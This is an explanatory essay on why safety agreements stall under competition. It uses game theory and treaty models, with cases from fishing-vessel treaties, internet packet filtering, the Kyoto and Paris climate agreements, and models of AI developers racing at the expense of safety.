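# Why well-intentioned safety proposals fail under competition: the political economy of coordination in emerging technologies

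## What has to happen before a safety proposal takes effect

Political economy is the study of how the division of burdens, benefits and power among parties shapes what they decide together. In new technology, it can help explain why governments and companies repeatedly agree that a danger is real, praise a measure against it, and then fail to carry the measure out. There are examples in climate treaties, arms control, biotechnology and AI, and a simpler one in the fishing industry.

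Thousands of fishers die at work every year. In 1977, at Torremolinos in Spain, states wrote a treaty on the safety of large fishing vessels under the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. They revised it in 1993, but too few states ratified either text (formally bound themselves to it) for it to take effect. A third text, the Cape Town Agreement of 2012, would take effect a year after 22 states with a combined 3,600 large vessels had consented to it. The IMO reported that 48 states publicly declared in October 2019 that they were determined to ratify the agreement by 11 October 2022. Twelve of them had already done so, and at most four of the other 36 met the deadline. The IMO (2022) counted 17 member states that month, with about 1,925 vessels. Argentina's accession on 24 February 2026 met both conditions, and the agreement takes effect in February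 2027. Of the 48 states that made the 2019 declaration, 25, including China and Indonesia, are not on the list of members that the IMO (2026) published after Argentina joined.

*What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015), a review of innovation studies, defines an emerging technology as one that is radically novel, grows relatively fast, has some lasting coherence as a field, and could change the economy and society considerably, though most of the change lies ahead and remains uncertain. This uncertainty makes agreement harder. Parties to a treaty on trawler safety can count drowned crews and price life rafts, but parties to an agreement on an emerging technology have to guess at both the danger and the value of what they would give up.

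The proposals considered here are made in good faith, meaning that the author wants the stated result, though the proposal itself may be poor. A government that proposes a ban to weaken a rival is not acting in good faith.

### The stages of implementation

Between a proposal and its effect lie five stages, and a proposal can fail at any of them.

| Stage | What has to happen | What failure means |
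|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | The parties whose conduct must change support the aim in public | They refuse or keep silent |
| Detailed agreement | They settle who must do what, by when, at whose cost, and who will check | The aim stays a slogan, or the text asks for nothing new |
| Adoption | Each party binds itself: a state ratifies, a legislature passes a law, a firm changes its rules | The text binds nobody, or only those with little to change |
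| Compliance | The parties do what they undertook to do | The rule is in force and conduct stays as it was |
| Upkeep | They go on doing it as costs, technology and governments change | They withdraw, dilute the rule or let it lapse |

These stages can happen in a different order. The fishing states settled their details in 2012 and made their most prominent endorsement seven years later. Endorsement is usually the easiest stage, and it may come from people who cannot bind anyone else. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites the statement *Pacing the frontier*, which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by July 2026, before that autumn's proposal to slow AI, though their signatures do not commit their employers.

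The fishing agreement stalled at the adoption stage, so it offers no evidence about compliance, but internet security does. Every packet of data carries a source address, which attackers can forge to flood a target with traffic while hiding its origin. A network operator can prevent this by checking the source addresses on packets that leave its network. Engineers have recommended this check for more than two decades, and in 2014 the Internet Society, a non-profit, began MANRS (Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security), a scheme in which operators could publicly commit to checking addresses.

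*Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) found no evidence that organisations that pledged to filter forged packets were more likely to do so properly. Of 205 participating organisations, 159 had made the pledge. In tests that visitors to participants' networks had probably run, 25 per cent of the networks let forged packets out, compared with 22 per cent of networks in general. In tests that participants had probably run on themselves, the figure was 11 per cent. *Martians Among Us* (2025) reports a similar gap between commitment and practice in 2023, when 235 participating networks that declared complete anti-forgery measures still carried packets with invalid source addresses. This is a looser test of filtering, since a network may pass on packets that began elsewhere. *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026)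 reports that only 1.6 per cent of the networks on the internet take part in the scheme.

Operators also failed to keep the filter in place. Luckie and colleagues noticed that temporary wireless networks at the internet industry's own technical meetings often lacked it. The operator would switch it on after a private warning, but the problem would recur a few months later.

### Two games and their remedies

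An operator may support the norm but not follow it because, as Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020) explain in *SAVing the Internet*, the operator bears the cost of filtering while the rest of the internet gets the benefit. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on others and that the party causing it does not take into account. An operator that lets forged packets out saves itself some work, while others suffer the resulting attacks.

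A public good is a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's use does not diminish. An internet with fewer forged packets is a public good, because operators that never filter out such packets benefit as much as those that do. De Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that private and common interests are easier to align when providers can restrict a good to those who have paid for it. When they cannot, a collective-action problem is likely, in which parties acting in their own interest produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together.

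Game theory can model the problem precisely with two networks, A and B. Suppose filtering lowers an operator's own payoff by 1 and spares the other network damage worth 3. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

| | B filters | B does not filter |
|---|---|---|
| A filters | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A does not filter | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B filters, A gets 2 by filtering and 3 by not filtering. If B does not filter, A gets −1 by filtering and 0 by not filtering. A therefore does better by defecting (leaving the filter off) whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 0, although both would have had 2 if they had filtered. The outcome in which neither filters is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, meaning the only set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone.

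This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of each player's payoffs, from best to worst: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. The exact numbers do not matter as long as they keep this order.

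A small change in the order produces a different game. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives these payoffs:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here A wants to hunt stag if B hunts stag and hare if B hunts hare, so the table has two Nash equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one with the stag. This is an assurance game, and it is difficult because each hunter's best choice depends on what he expects the other to do. If A puts the chance that B will hunt stag at *p*, hunting stag is worth 4*p* on average and hunting hare is worth 3 for certain, so A should hunt stag only if *p* is above three quarters. If *p* is lower, A should hunt hare, even if he knows that both of them would prefer the stag.

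This problem gets worse as the number of parties grows. If success requires all eleven parties to cooperate, and each thinks every other party is as likely as not to do so, then each puts the chance that the other ten all cooperate at less than one in a thousand. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) traces the distinction between the many-player forms of the two games to the economist Amartya Sen in 1967.

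The two games need different remedies. A visible first step or a believable promise can settle an assurance game such as the stag hunt. Once A has visibly set out for the stag, B does best to follow, and A sets out because it foresees this. Neither remedy makes a difference in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma such as the filtering game, because B's best choice does not depend on what it expects A to do. If A filters first, B already has its benefit of 3 and still saves 1 by leaving its own filter off. A foresees this, so it does not filter either.

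Solving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs. A fine of more than 1 for not filtering would make filtering the better choice whatever the other operator did. A weaker measure would turn the dilemma into an assurance game, which Hammond thinks a utilitarian should want. Suppose that operators who filter refuse some traffic from those who do not, at a cost of 2 to the operator refused. Defecting against a filterer now yields 1 instead of 3, less than the 2 from mutual filtering, while two operators who both leave the filter off still get 0. Filtering is then worthwhile for any operator who thinks the other is more likely than not to filter, so credible expectations of filtering can be enough to bring it about.

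Luckie and colleagues found that private warnings to network operators had no visible effect on outgoing forgeries. In April 2018 they began publishing the names of failing networks on operators' mailing lists. The risk of embarrassment gave operators a small incentive to act, and repairs rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month. A training programme in Brazil supported the improvement there, so publicity may not explain the whole increase. Blocks of addresses with no sign of repair still outnumbered the repaired ones by more than twelve to one.

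The payoffs of real parties are not given, so analysts can disagree about which game they are playing. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work, tend to assume that each state gains by racing whatever its rival does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the dangers make it a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives both games from one model of two states. If the states think losing control of the technology would do little harm, both race. If they think the harm would be greater, a mutual pause can also be stable, provided each trusts the other, and if they think it would be very great, each pauses whatever the other does. The model rests on assumed values, including a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing, so it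 cannot show which case matches the real world. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. The model does show that evidence about a danger can change the game as well as the players' opinions, because each party acts on the payoffs it perceives.

### Incentives, bad design and bad faith

Incentives are only one possible reason a proposal stalls. The proposal may have been unworkable, too burdensome for what it achieved, or aimed at the wrong danger. Or its supporters may have been insincere and wanted credit for backing it without wanting it to take effect. These explanations lead to different predictions. If incentives are to blame, the same parties should act on the same text once their incentives or their expectations of one another change. If the text was flawed, it should do better after a rewrite. If the supporters were insincere, they should still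 fail to act even when acting has become easy and everyone else has done so.

The fishing case is mixed by that test. The IMO blamed the failure of the 1977 treaty mainly on how complex it was to implement, and its account of the legal framework says the 2012 text was meant to remove difficulties that states with large fleets had met. The new text eventually gathered enough members, which supports the design explanation, but this took more than thirteen years. Competition may be part of the reason, since a state that binds its own fleet raises its owners' costs while other states' boats fish the same waters without them. Ordinary slowness also played some part, as several states were partway through ratifying when the 2022 date passed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Cape Town Agreement of 2012* records that the United Kingdom, one of the 2019 signers, joined on 25 March 2026, a month after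 the threshold was met. That timing doesn't settle whether the United Kingdom was sincere when it signed, because it may have been waiting for others to join or may simply have finished its paperwork in March.

Incentives don't fully explain which filters operators use. Operators can also filter incoming packets that falsely claim to come from inside their network. This protects their own systems, so incentives alone should make it the more common of the two filters. But Luckie and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the networks they tested failed to filter outgoing forgeries, while at least two thirds failed to filter incoming ones. Some operators believed they had the filter in place but had never verified it across their whole network, and a 2017 survey of 84 operators found that many lacked the knowledge or time to maintain one. Lack of skill and attention can stop a party from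 adopting a measure that is plainly in its interest, and changing the incentives won't help an operator who thinks the filter is already in place.

A stalled proposal may have deserved to stall. In these games, "cooperation" describes how the players treat one another, not whether the outcome is good for anyone else. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, two bank robbers who cooperate get off with token sentences. Two firms that fail to hold up a cartel price face the same dilemma, and their customers benefit from the failure. Incentives can therefore explain why a measure was not carried out, but whether it should have been depends on its merits, which need a separate argument.

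Six mechanisms recur among safety measures that failed. Free riding keeps parties from adopting an agreement or gives them a reason to leave it. Parties racing for a prize comply less over time. Doubts about verification keep parties from reaching a detailed agreement, and parties later fail to keep up promises that no longer suit them. Lobbying weakens the details and blocks adoption, and approval procedures that require many parties to consent can hold up adoption even when most are willing.

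## Free riding: why parties stay out of agreements that would help them

A party free rides when it benefits from others' restraint or spending without contributing its own. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that free riding usually keeps large groups from organising to pursue a common interest, even when every member wants the result. Many political scientists of the time had taken it for granted that people with a common interest would organise.

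Olson's argument depends on how much of the benefit goes to the member who pays. Suppose a lighthouse costs 100 and would save shipowners 1,000 in wrecks. A company that owns a fifth of the ships would save 200, so it will build the lighthouse alone if necessary, and its competitors will use it for free. If a hundred companies each own one per cent of the ships, each would save only 10, so nobody builds the lighthouse, even though it is still worth ten times its cost. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to provide the good by itself.

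Large groups have other handicaps. They are harder to organise, and no one notices when a single member stops paying. Olson thought that the large groups that do organise mostly rely on coercion, such as a union rule that only members may work in a factory, or on benefits that only members receive. His examples of such benefits included the medical journals and the help with malpractice suits that American doctors got from their association.

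The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of cooperation that a simple reading of Olson would rule out. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best spots. After a decade of trial and error, they agreed on a list of named locations. Each September they drew lots for starting places, and every day each boat moved one place along the coast, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. Anyone who cheated would be taking a spot that another fisher was waiting to use, so policing the agreement took almost no effort.

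Ostrom found that in lasting arrangements, it was clear who could use the resource, users helped write the rules and watched one another, and penalties began small and rose with repeated offences. She also studied failures, including Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where more fishers, split into rival groups, competed for the catch.

Her successes are hard to copy among states because no country can keep another from enjoying a stable climate, whereas a village can keep strangers off its fishing grounds. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, adds that national legislation had already given the Alanya fishers' cooperative authority over such matters, and he warns against applying results from one setting to the other.

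### How many countries will sign

No higher authority can force states to contribute, so a treaty between them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) concluded that such treaties can often achieve little. His later paper gives a version of the argument that requires only arithmetic.

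In a simple model, N identical countries can each act, for instance by cutting emissions. Acting costs a country *c* and gives every country, itself included, a benefit *b*. The cost is greater than *b*, so no country gains by acting alone, but less than N*b*, so all of them would be better off if everyone acted than if nobody did. This is a prisoner's dilemma with N players.

If the countries can write a treaty, each first decides whether to join. The members then decide together whether to act, choosing the option with the higher joint payoff, while outsiders decide individually and never act. In a treaty with *k* members, each member gets *kb* − *c* if they all act and nothing if they don't, so they act only when *kb* is at least *c*. The stable treaty is the smallest one that meets this condition.

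With 100 countries, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 3.5, that number is four.

| Members | Each member gets | A member would get by leaving | Each outsider gets | Total for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 386 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 482.5 |
| 50 | 46.5 | 49 | 50 | 4,825 |
| 100 | 96.5 | 99 | – | 9,650 |

Four members stay because the treaty would collapse if any of them left. Acting would cost each of the other three 3.5 and bring only 3, so they would stop, and the leaver would lose its 0.5. A fifth member does better by leaving, because the other four carry on without it and its payoff rises from 1.5 to 4. Every larger treaty is unstable for the same reason. Even with all 100 countries signed up, a country that leaves raises its payoff from 96.5 to 99. The stable treaty yields a total payoff of 386, which is 4 per cent of what full cooperation would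 yield.

The 96 outsiders do eight times as well as the four members, so every country would prefer to stay out. Barrett notes that the treaty has turned the dilemma into a game of chicken, in which each country wants others to join but would rather join itself than see nobody join. The model doesn't determine which four join.

The members could not hold all 100 countries together by threatening to stop acting for good as soon as anyone left, because countries would not believe the threat. Once a country had left, the other 99 would each get 95.5 by carrying on and nothing by stopping. They would want to carry on, and a country thinking of leaving can work that out in advance. Barrett requires that the punishers would want to carry out any punishment they threaten, and this requirement keeps the treaty small. He shows that it also keeps the treaty small when the game is repeated without end,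 although the usual theory allows cooperation among any number of patient players in such games.

Barrett set out to prove Olson's claim about small groups, but he found that "small" has no fixed size. If the cost in the example rises from 3.5 to 99.5, all 100 countries become indispensable. All of them sign and stay, but each gains only 0.5, for a total of 50. In this model, full participation is possible only where it achieves little. When the remedy is cheap and the benefits are large, only a few countries sign.

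The exact figure of four depends on countries being identical, on their choice being all-or-nothing, and on each contribution being worth the same as the last, so it isn't a reliable guide to real treaties. A chapter published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes an earlier version in which countries choose how much pollution to cut. With ten countries, three sign, which raises total net benefits from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, the stable treaty can have anywhere from no members to every country. When countries differ, those with the most to gain are the most likely to join, which helps explain how a treaty gets started.

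This version of Barrett's model also assumes that countries cannot pay one another to join or penalise those that stay out. It therefore leaves out incentives like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which give countries outside the agreement a reason to sign.

### Depth against participation

States usually comply with treaties once they are in force. In the 1990s, the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states do so largely because of a norm of compliance, and that treaties hardly ever need sanctions. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?". They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty is easy to obey, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that governments agreed to little.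 In a passage Barrett quotes, they suggest that states avoid deep cooperation because they are "unwilling or unable to pay the costs of enforcement".

In the example above, if acting cost a country 0.8 and brought it a benefit of 1, all 100 countries would act whether or not a treaty existed. A treaty requiring them to act would have universal membership and perfect compliance but would not change what any country did.

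Barrett thought the two camps were addressing different questions, because the Chayeses looked only at compliance while their critics didn't separate it from the decision to join. International law has a norm that states comply with treaties they have joined, but no norm that they must join. His model therefore assumes, as the Chayeses did, that members always comply, yet only four states out of 100 sign. This result supports the pessimistic conclusion of Downs and his colleagues, but the problem in the model is that states don't join.

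Negotiators can try to attract more members by requiring less of each. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) models a treaty whose members cooperate only partially and finds that it can grow large even from a small start. The paper describes a choice between agreements that are narrow, deep and long-lived and agreements that are broad, shallow and short-lived. Negotiators of the two main climate agreements of the past thirty years made opposite choices between depth and breadth.

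### Kyoto: binding targets for a few

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. China, India and other developing countries ratified it without having to take on targets. The United States signed the protocol in 1998 but never ratified it. In July 1997, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound rich countries without committing developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy.

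Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol with a target of 6 per cent below 1990 emissions, but its emissions rose. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a further 30 per cent as a penalty. In December 2011 Canada gave a year's notice of withdrawal, and it left before the final accounts were drawn up. Its environment minister said that staying in would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars, largely on other countries' emission credits. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the protocol but took no target for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment setting that period's targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

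Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen examined the final accounts in 2016 and found that all 36 countries that had taken part fully in the first period met their targets, nine of them by using credits or allowances from elsewhere. Together these countries beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but 2.2 billion tonnes of that was what negotiators called "hot air", meaning spare allowances held by former communist countries, whose targets were based on 1990 emissions and whose industry had collapsed soon afterwards.

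This is close to what Downs and his colleagues would expect. The countries with the easiest targets complied, and two that would have found their targets expensive stayed out or left. Barrett noted at the time that Kyoto, unlike Montreal, had no mechanism to deter free riders. Kyoto's penalty applied only to members, who could avoid it by leaving or declining the next target.

The European Union fits the theory less well. Its members formed a far larger group than the model would predict, none of them left, and they took on deeper cuts for the second period. However, the Union wrote the national targets into its own law, which its courts can enforce, and the model excludes that kind of enforcement.

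### Paris: voluntary targets for nearly everyone

The Paris Agreement of 2015 made the opposite choice. Nearly every state joined. Each sets its own target, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. Governments must report their progress but face no penalty for missing a target or choosing a weak one. The agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

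Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the targets with that aim. In its October 2026 report, UNEP concluded that warming will inevitably exceed 1.5°C by more than a small margin. On the best remaining path, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives the cuts that this path requires and the cuts that the pledges would deliver. A copy of the report's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) also gives the cuts needed to stay below 2°C.

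| Change in world emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if countries carry them out in full | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | −11% | −24% |
| Needed for the lowest remaining overshoot of 1.5°C | −18% | −45% |

Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the pledges would lead to 2.6°C of warming this century and current policies to 2.8°C. Governments are therefore missing their pledges, but by less than the pledges miss the agreed aim. This is a failure of depth, as we would expect from the theory when each party sets its own task. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026), who contributed to the report, observes that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets weaker than what current trends would achieve anyway. Such a pledge has no depth under the definition of Downs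 and his colleagues.

The United States is now outside the Paris Agreement. It first left in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021 (21st Century Chronicle). Its second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, and its withdrawal from the parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations notices *United States of America*, 2025, and *United States of America*, 2026). According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, no other country has ever announced that it would leave the convention.

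*U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the second exit will make a return harder, because only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that Democratic politicians at the UN climate conference in Turkey in November 2026 promised that the United States would come back. One member of Congress said a renewed leading role would have to wait for a Democratic administration in 2029.

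Free riding explains this exit poorly. A government that wanted others to bear the cost of cutting emissions could have stayed in, set a weak target and missed it without penalty. Leaving spared it little more than some reporting and some pressure to pay into climate funds. Some political scientists think climate politics is mainly a conflict over who wins and loses within each country, and a withdrawal that follows changes of president fits their account better than Barrett's.

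Defenders of the Paris Agreement point to lower warming projections and slower growth in emissions. When countries adopted the agreement, projected warming this century was 3 to 3.5°C, according to a UNEP text reprinted in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. UNEP has credited the agreement with a key role in lowering those projections, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since. Over the past decade 63 countries cut their emissions, though increases in 124 others were four times as large.

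How much Paris contributed to the improvement is uncertain. Solar and wind power have spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts of 2015. Once a clean power station is the cheaper one to build, a country gains by building it whatever other countries do, so the dilemma disappears for that decision. National policies helped to bring costs down, and UNEP finds evidence that such policies reduce emissions. Paris may have encouraged some of these policies, but cheaper solar panels, or policies that governments would have adopted anyway, could also explain the fall in projected warming.

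The trend can also reverse. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully delivered on their pledges. The latest report, a year later, puts the figure at 2.6°C. Rogelj attributes the worsening outlook mainly to American policy reversals.

### How far AI safety is a public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) applies the same reasoning to AI. A company that makes its systems safer pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. No one can limit protection from a worldwide accident to those who paid for it. Companies and states may therefore spend too little on safety and rely on others to provide it.

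The comparison suits some parts of AI safety better than others. Published research on how to test a model or how to see what it is computing is a public good in the strict sense. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety techniques also make systems more capable, so a government may keep them secret for fear of helping a rival. Developers can also charge for some kinds of safety, because customers will pay more for a system that doesn't delete their files.

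A developer also bears part of the risk it creates, since a serious accident could bring lawsuits, drive customers away or harm its staff. Suppose a precaution costs the developer 10 and reduces the expected harm to the world by 1,000. If 2 per cent of that harm would fall on the developer, it saves 20 and, like Olson's lighthouse company, takes the precaution without any agreement. But it will refuse a second precaution that costs 30 and does as much good, although the world would gain 970 on balance. How much safety a developer provides without an agreement depends on its share of the harm and on how likely it thinks the harm is. That share is limited, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

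Cooperation should also be easier in AI because fewer parties are involved. Nearly 200 states share the climate, while only a few companies build frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day. With five parties instead of 100, and the same cost and benefit as before, Barrett's treaty still has four members, but they secure 80 per cent of the possible gain.

The incentive to free ride also depends on how the parties' contributions combine. In Barrett's model, each country's contribution adds the same amount. But if one careless developer can cause the disaster by itself, precautions work only if every developer takes them. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link good in 1983. Suppose each of the five developers gets a benefit of 5 if all are careful and nothing otherwise, and that care costs 3.5. A developer that expects the other four to be careful gets 1.5 by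 joining them and nothing by holding out, so it has no incentive to free ride. This makes the situation an assurance game, like the stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

Both versions leave out the customers a developer might gain by staying outside. A country that ignores a climate treaty gets the cleaner air and saves the cost of cutting its own emissions. An AI company that ignores an agreement to slow down could also take its rivals' customers, and it could take more of them if its rivals kept to the agreement more carefully.

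## Racing: why a prize for coming first weakens caution

Companies that can take a cautious rival's customers are in a race, where the reward depends on being ahead. A company that slows down to take precautions pays for them and also improves a rival's chance of winning the prize. The resulting pressure to cut precautions is called race dynamics.

How much a company loses by being cautious in a race depends on whether its rivals are cautious too. Suppose two companies are level and each could spend six extra months testing its next product. If both do so, they stay level and lose only six months of sales. If only one does, it falls six months behind and could lose its market.

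### Capability, safety and the winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each of the *n* teams is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms every team.

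A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* is the teams' enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The maximum skill, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 2, the strongest team can be up to 2 points ahead of the weakest, while a team that drops every precaution gains only 1 point.

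The model is easiest to solve when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety level by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, so its expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and its AI is now ε more likely to fail, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

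When μ is 1 and enmity is full, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose one fifth, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. If enmity falls to one half, teams in a two-team race take every precaution. The teams don't want a disaster and don't misjudge its probability, but they accept these risks because each gives some weight to beating the others.

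Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
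| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Teams that know only their own capability skip precautions if they are weak and take more care if they are strong. When all capabilities are public, the leader is only as careful as its lead over the runner-up allows. If it were more careful than that, the runner-up could drop its own precautions and overtake, so the danger is greatest when the top two are nearly tied.

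More teams usually mean more danger. Extra teams can reduce it only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and enmity at one half, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams would be better off not knowing how capable they and their rivals are. They noted, however, that the risk is sometimes higher when teams know only their own capability than when they also know their rivals'. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at one half, the risk is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each also knows the other's.

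### When knowing a rival's position is dangerous

In that model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) changed the rule so that a lead only improves the odds. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)), where *m* is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 62 per cent when it is 5 and 99 per cent when it is 50. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

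When states can see each other's capabilities, both relax if they are far apart, and both cut safety if they are close. In a highly decisive race, the harm from near ties outweighs the benefit of wide gaps, so public knowledge is the more dangerous. As decisiveness falls, a state gains less by cutting corners even in a near tie, and public knowledge becomes the safer of the two. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, the switch came at an *m* of 6. The earlier warning about information therefore applies to races in which a small lead settles the outcome.

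Decisiveness probably rises as a project nears its end. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the remaining work would take, and it spent heavily to finish first. Germany was much further behind than the Americans feared. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would not succeed.

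Ignorance had a similar effect on the missile race. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building quickly. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases show how the model could apply, but they don't test it, because nobody has measured *m* for a historical race and the researchers chose cases that match their predictions.

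In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. An extension of the model brings back free riding by letting the loser's experiments cause one too. Each state then keeps less of the benefit of its own caution, so both take less care. If no state knows its capability, enmity is full, and both states' precautions count equally, the safety level halves unless caution was attractive enough to keep it at its maximum.

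A race can be more dangerous when one side is well ahead than when the two are close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding when to use a risky technology. In an early version, as summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap raises the risk if the two states are bitter enemies and lowers it if they are not. A state that is behind and badly fears losing may use an unsafe technology because it has no other way to catch up.

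### How the number of firms changes the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. They find that when the same total resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

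The model also has a critical number of companies, below which a company that reaches AGI can expect to gain from it. Above that number, the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, but the companies race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

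Suppose ten equal companies are racing for a prize worth 100 to the winner, with a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which there is no prize and every company loses 300. Even a company certain of winning the race would expect to lose 20, because its expected gain of 70 is smaller than its expected loss of 90. A company that drops out still expects to lose 90, because the other nine carry on. If it stays, its one-in-ten chance of winning reduces that expected loss to 83. All ten therefore stay in, although every one of them would prefer that nobody raced.

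The University of Chicago article suggests that the race could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster, ask for regulation and still invest billions. A company that wants a slower race can gain from a rule that binds everyone, even if it would lose by slowing down alone. But a company might also behave this way because it expects the rules to hurt its rivals more than itself.

The effect of computing limits also depends on the number of companies. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when there are few companies, because developers can put resources into precautions as well as speed, but more dangerous when there are many. A tax or cap on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe. Mergers reduce the pressure in this model, though two companies are enough for a race.

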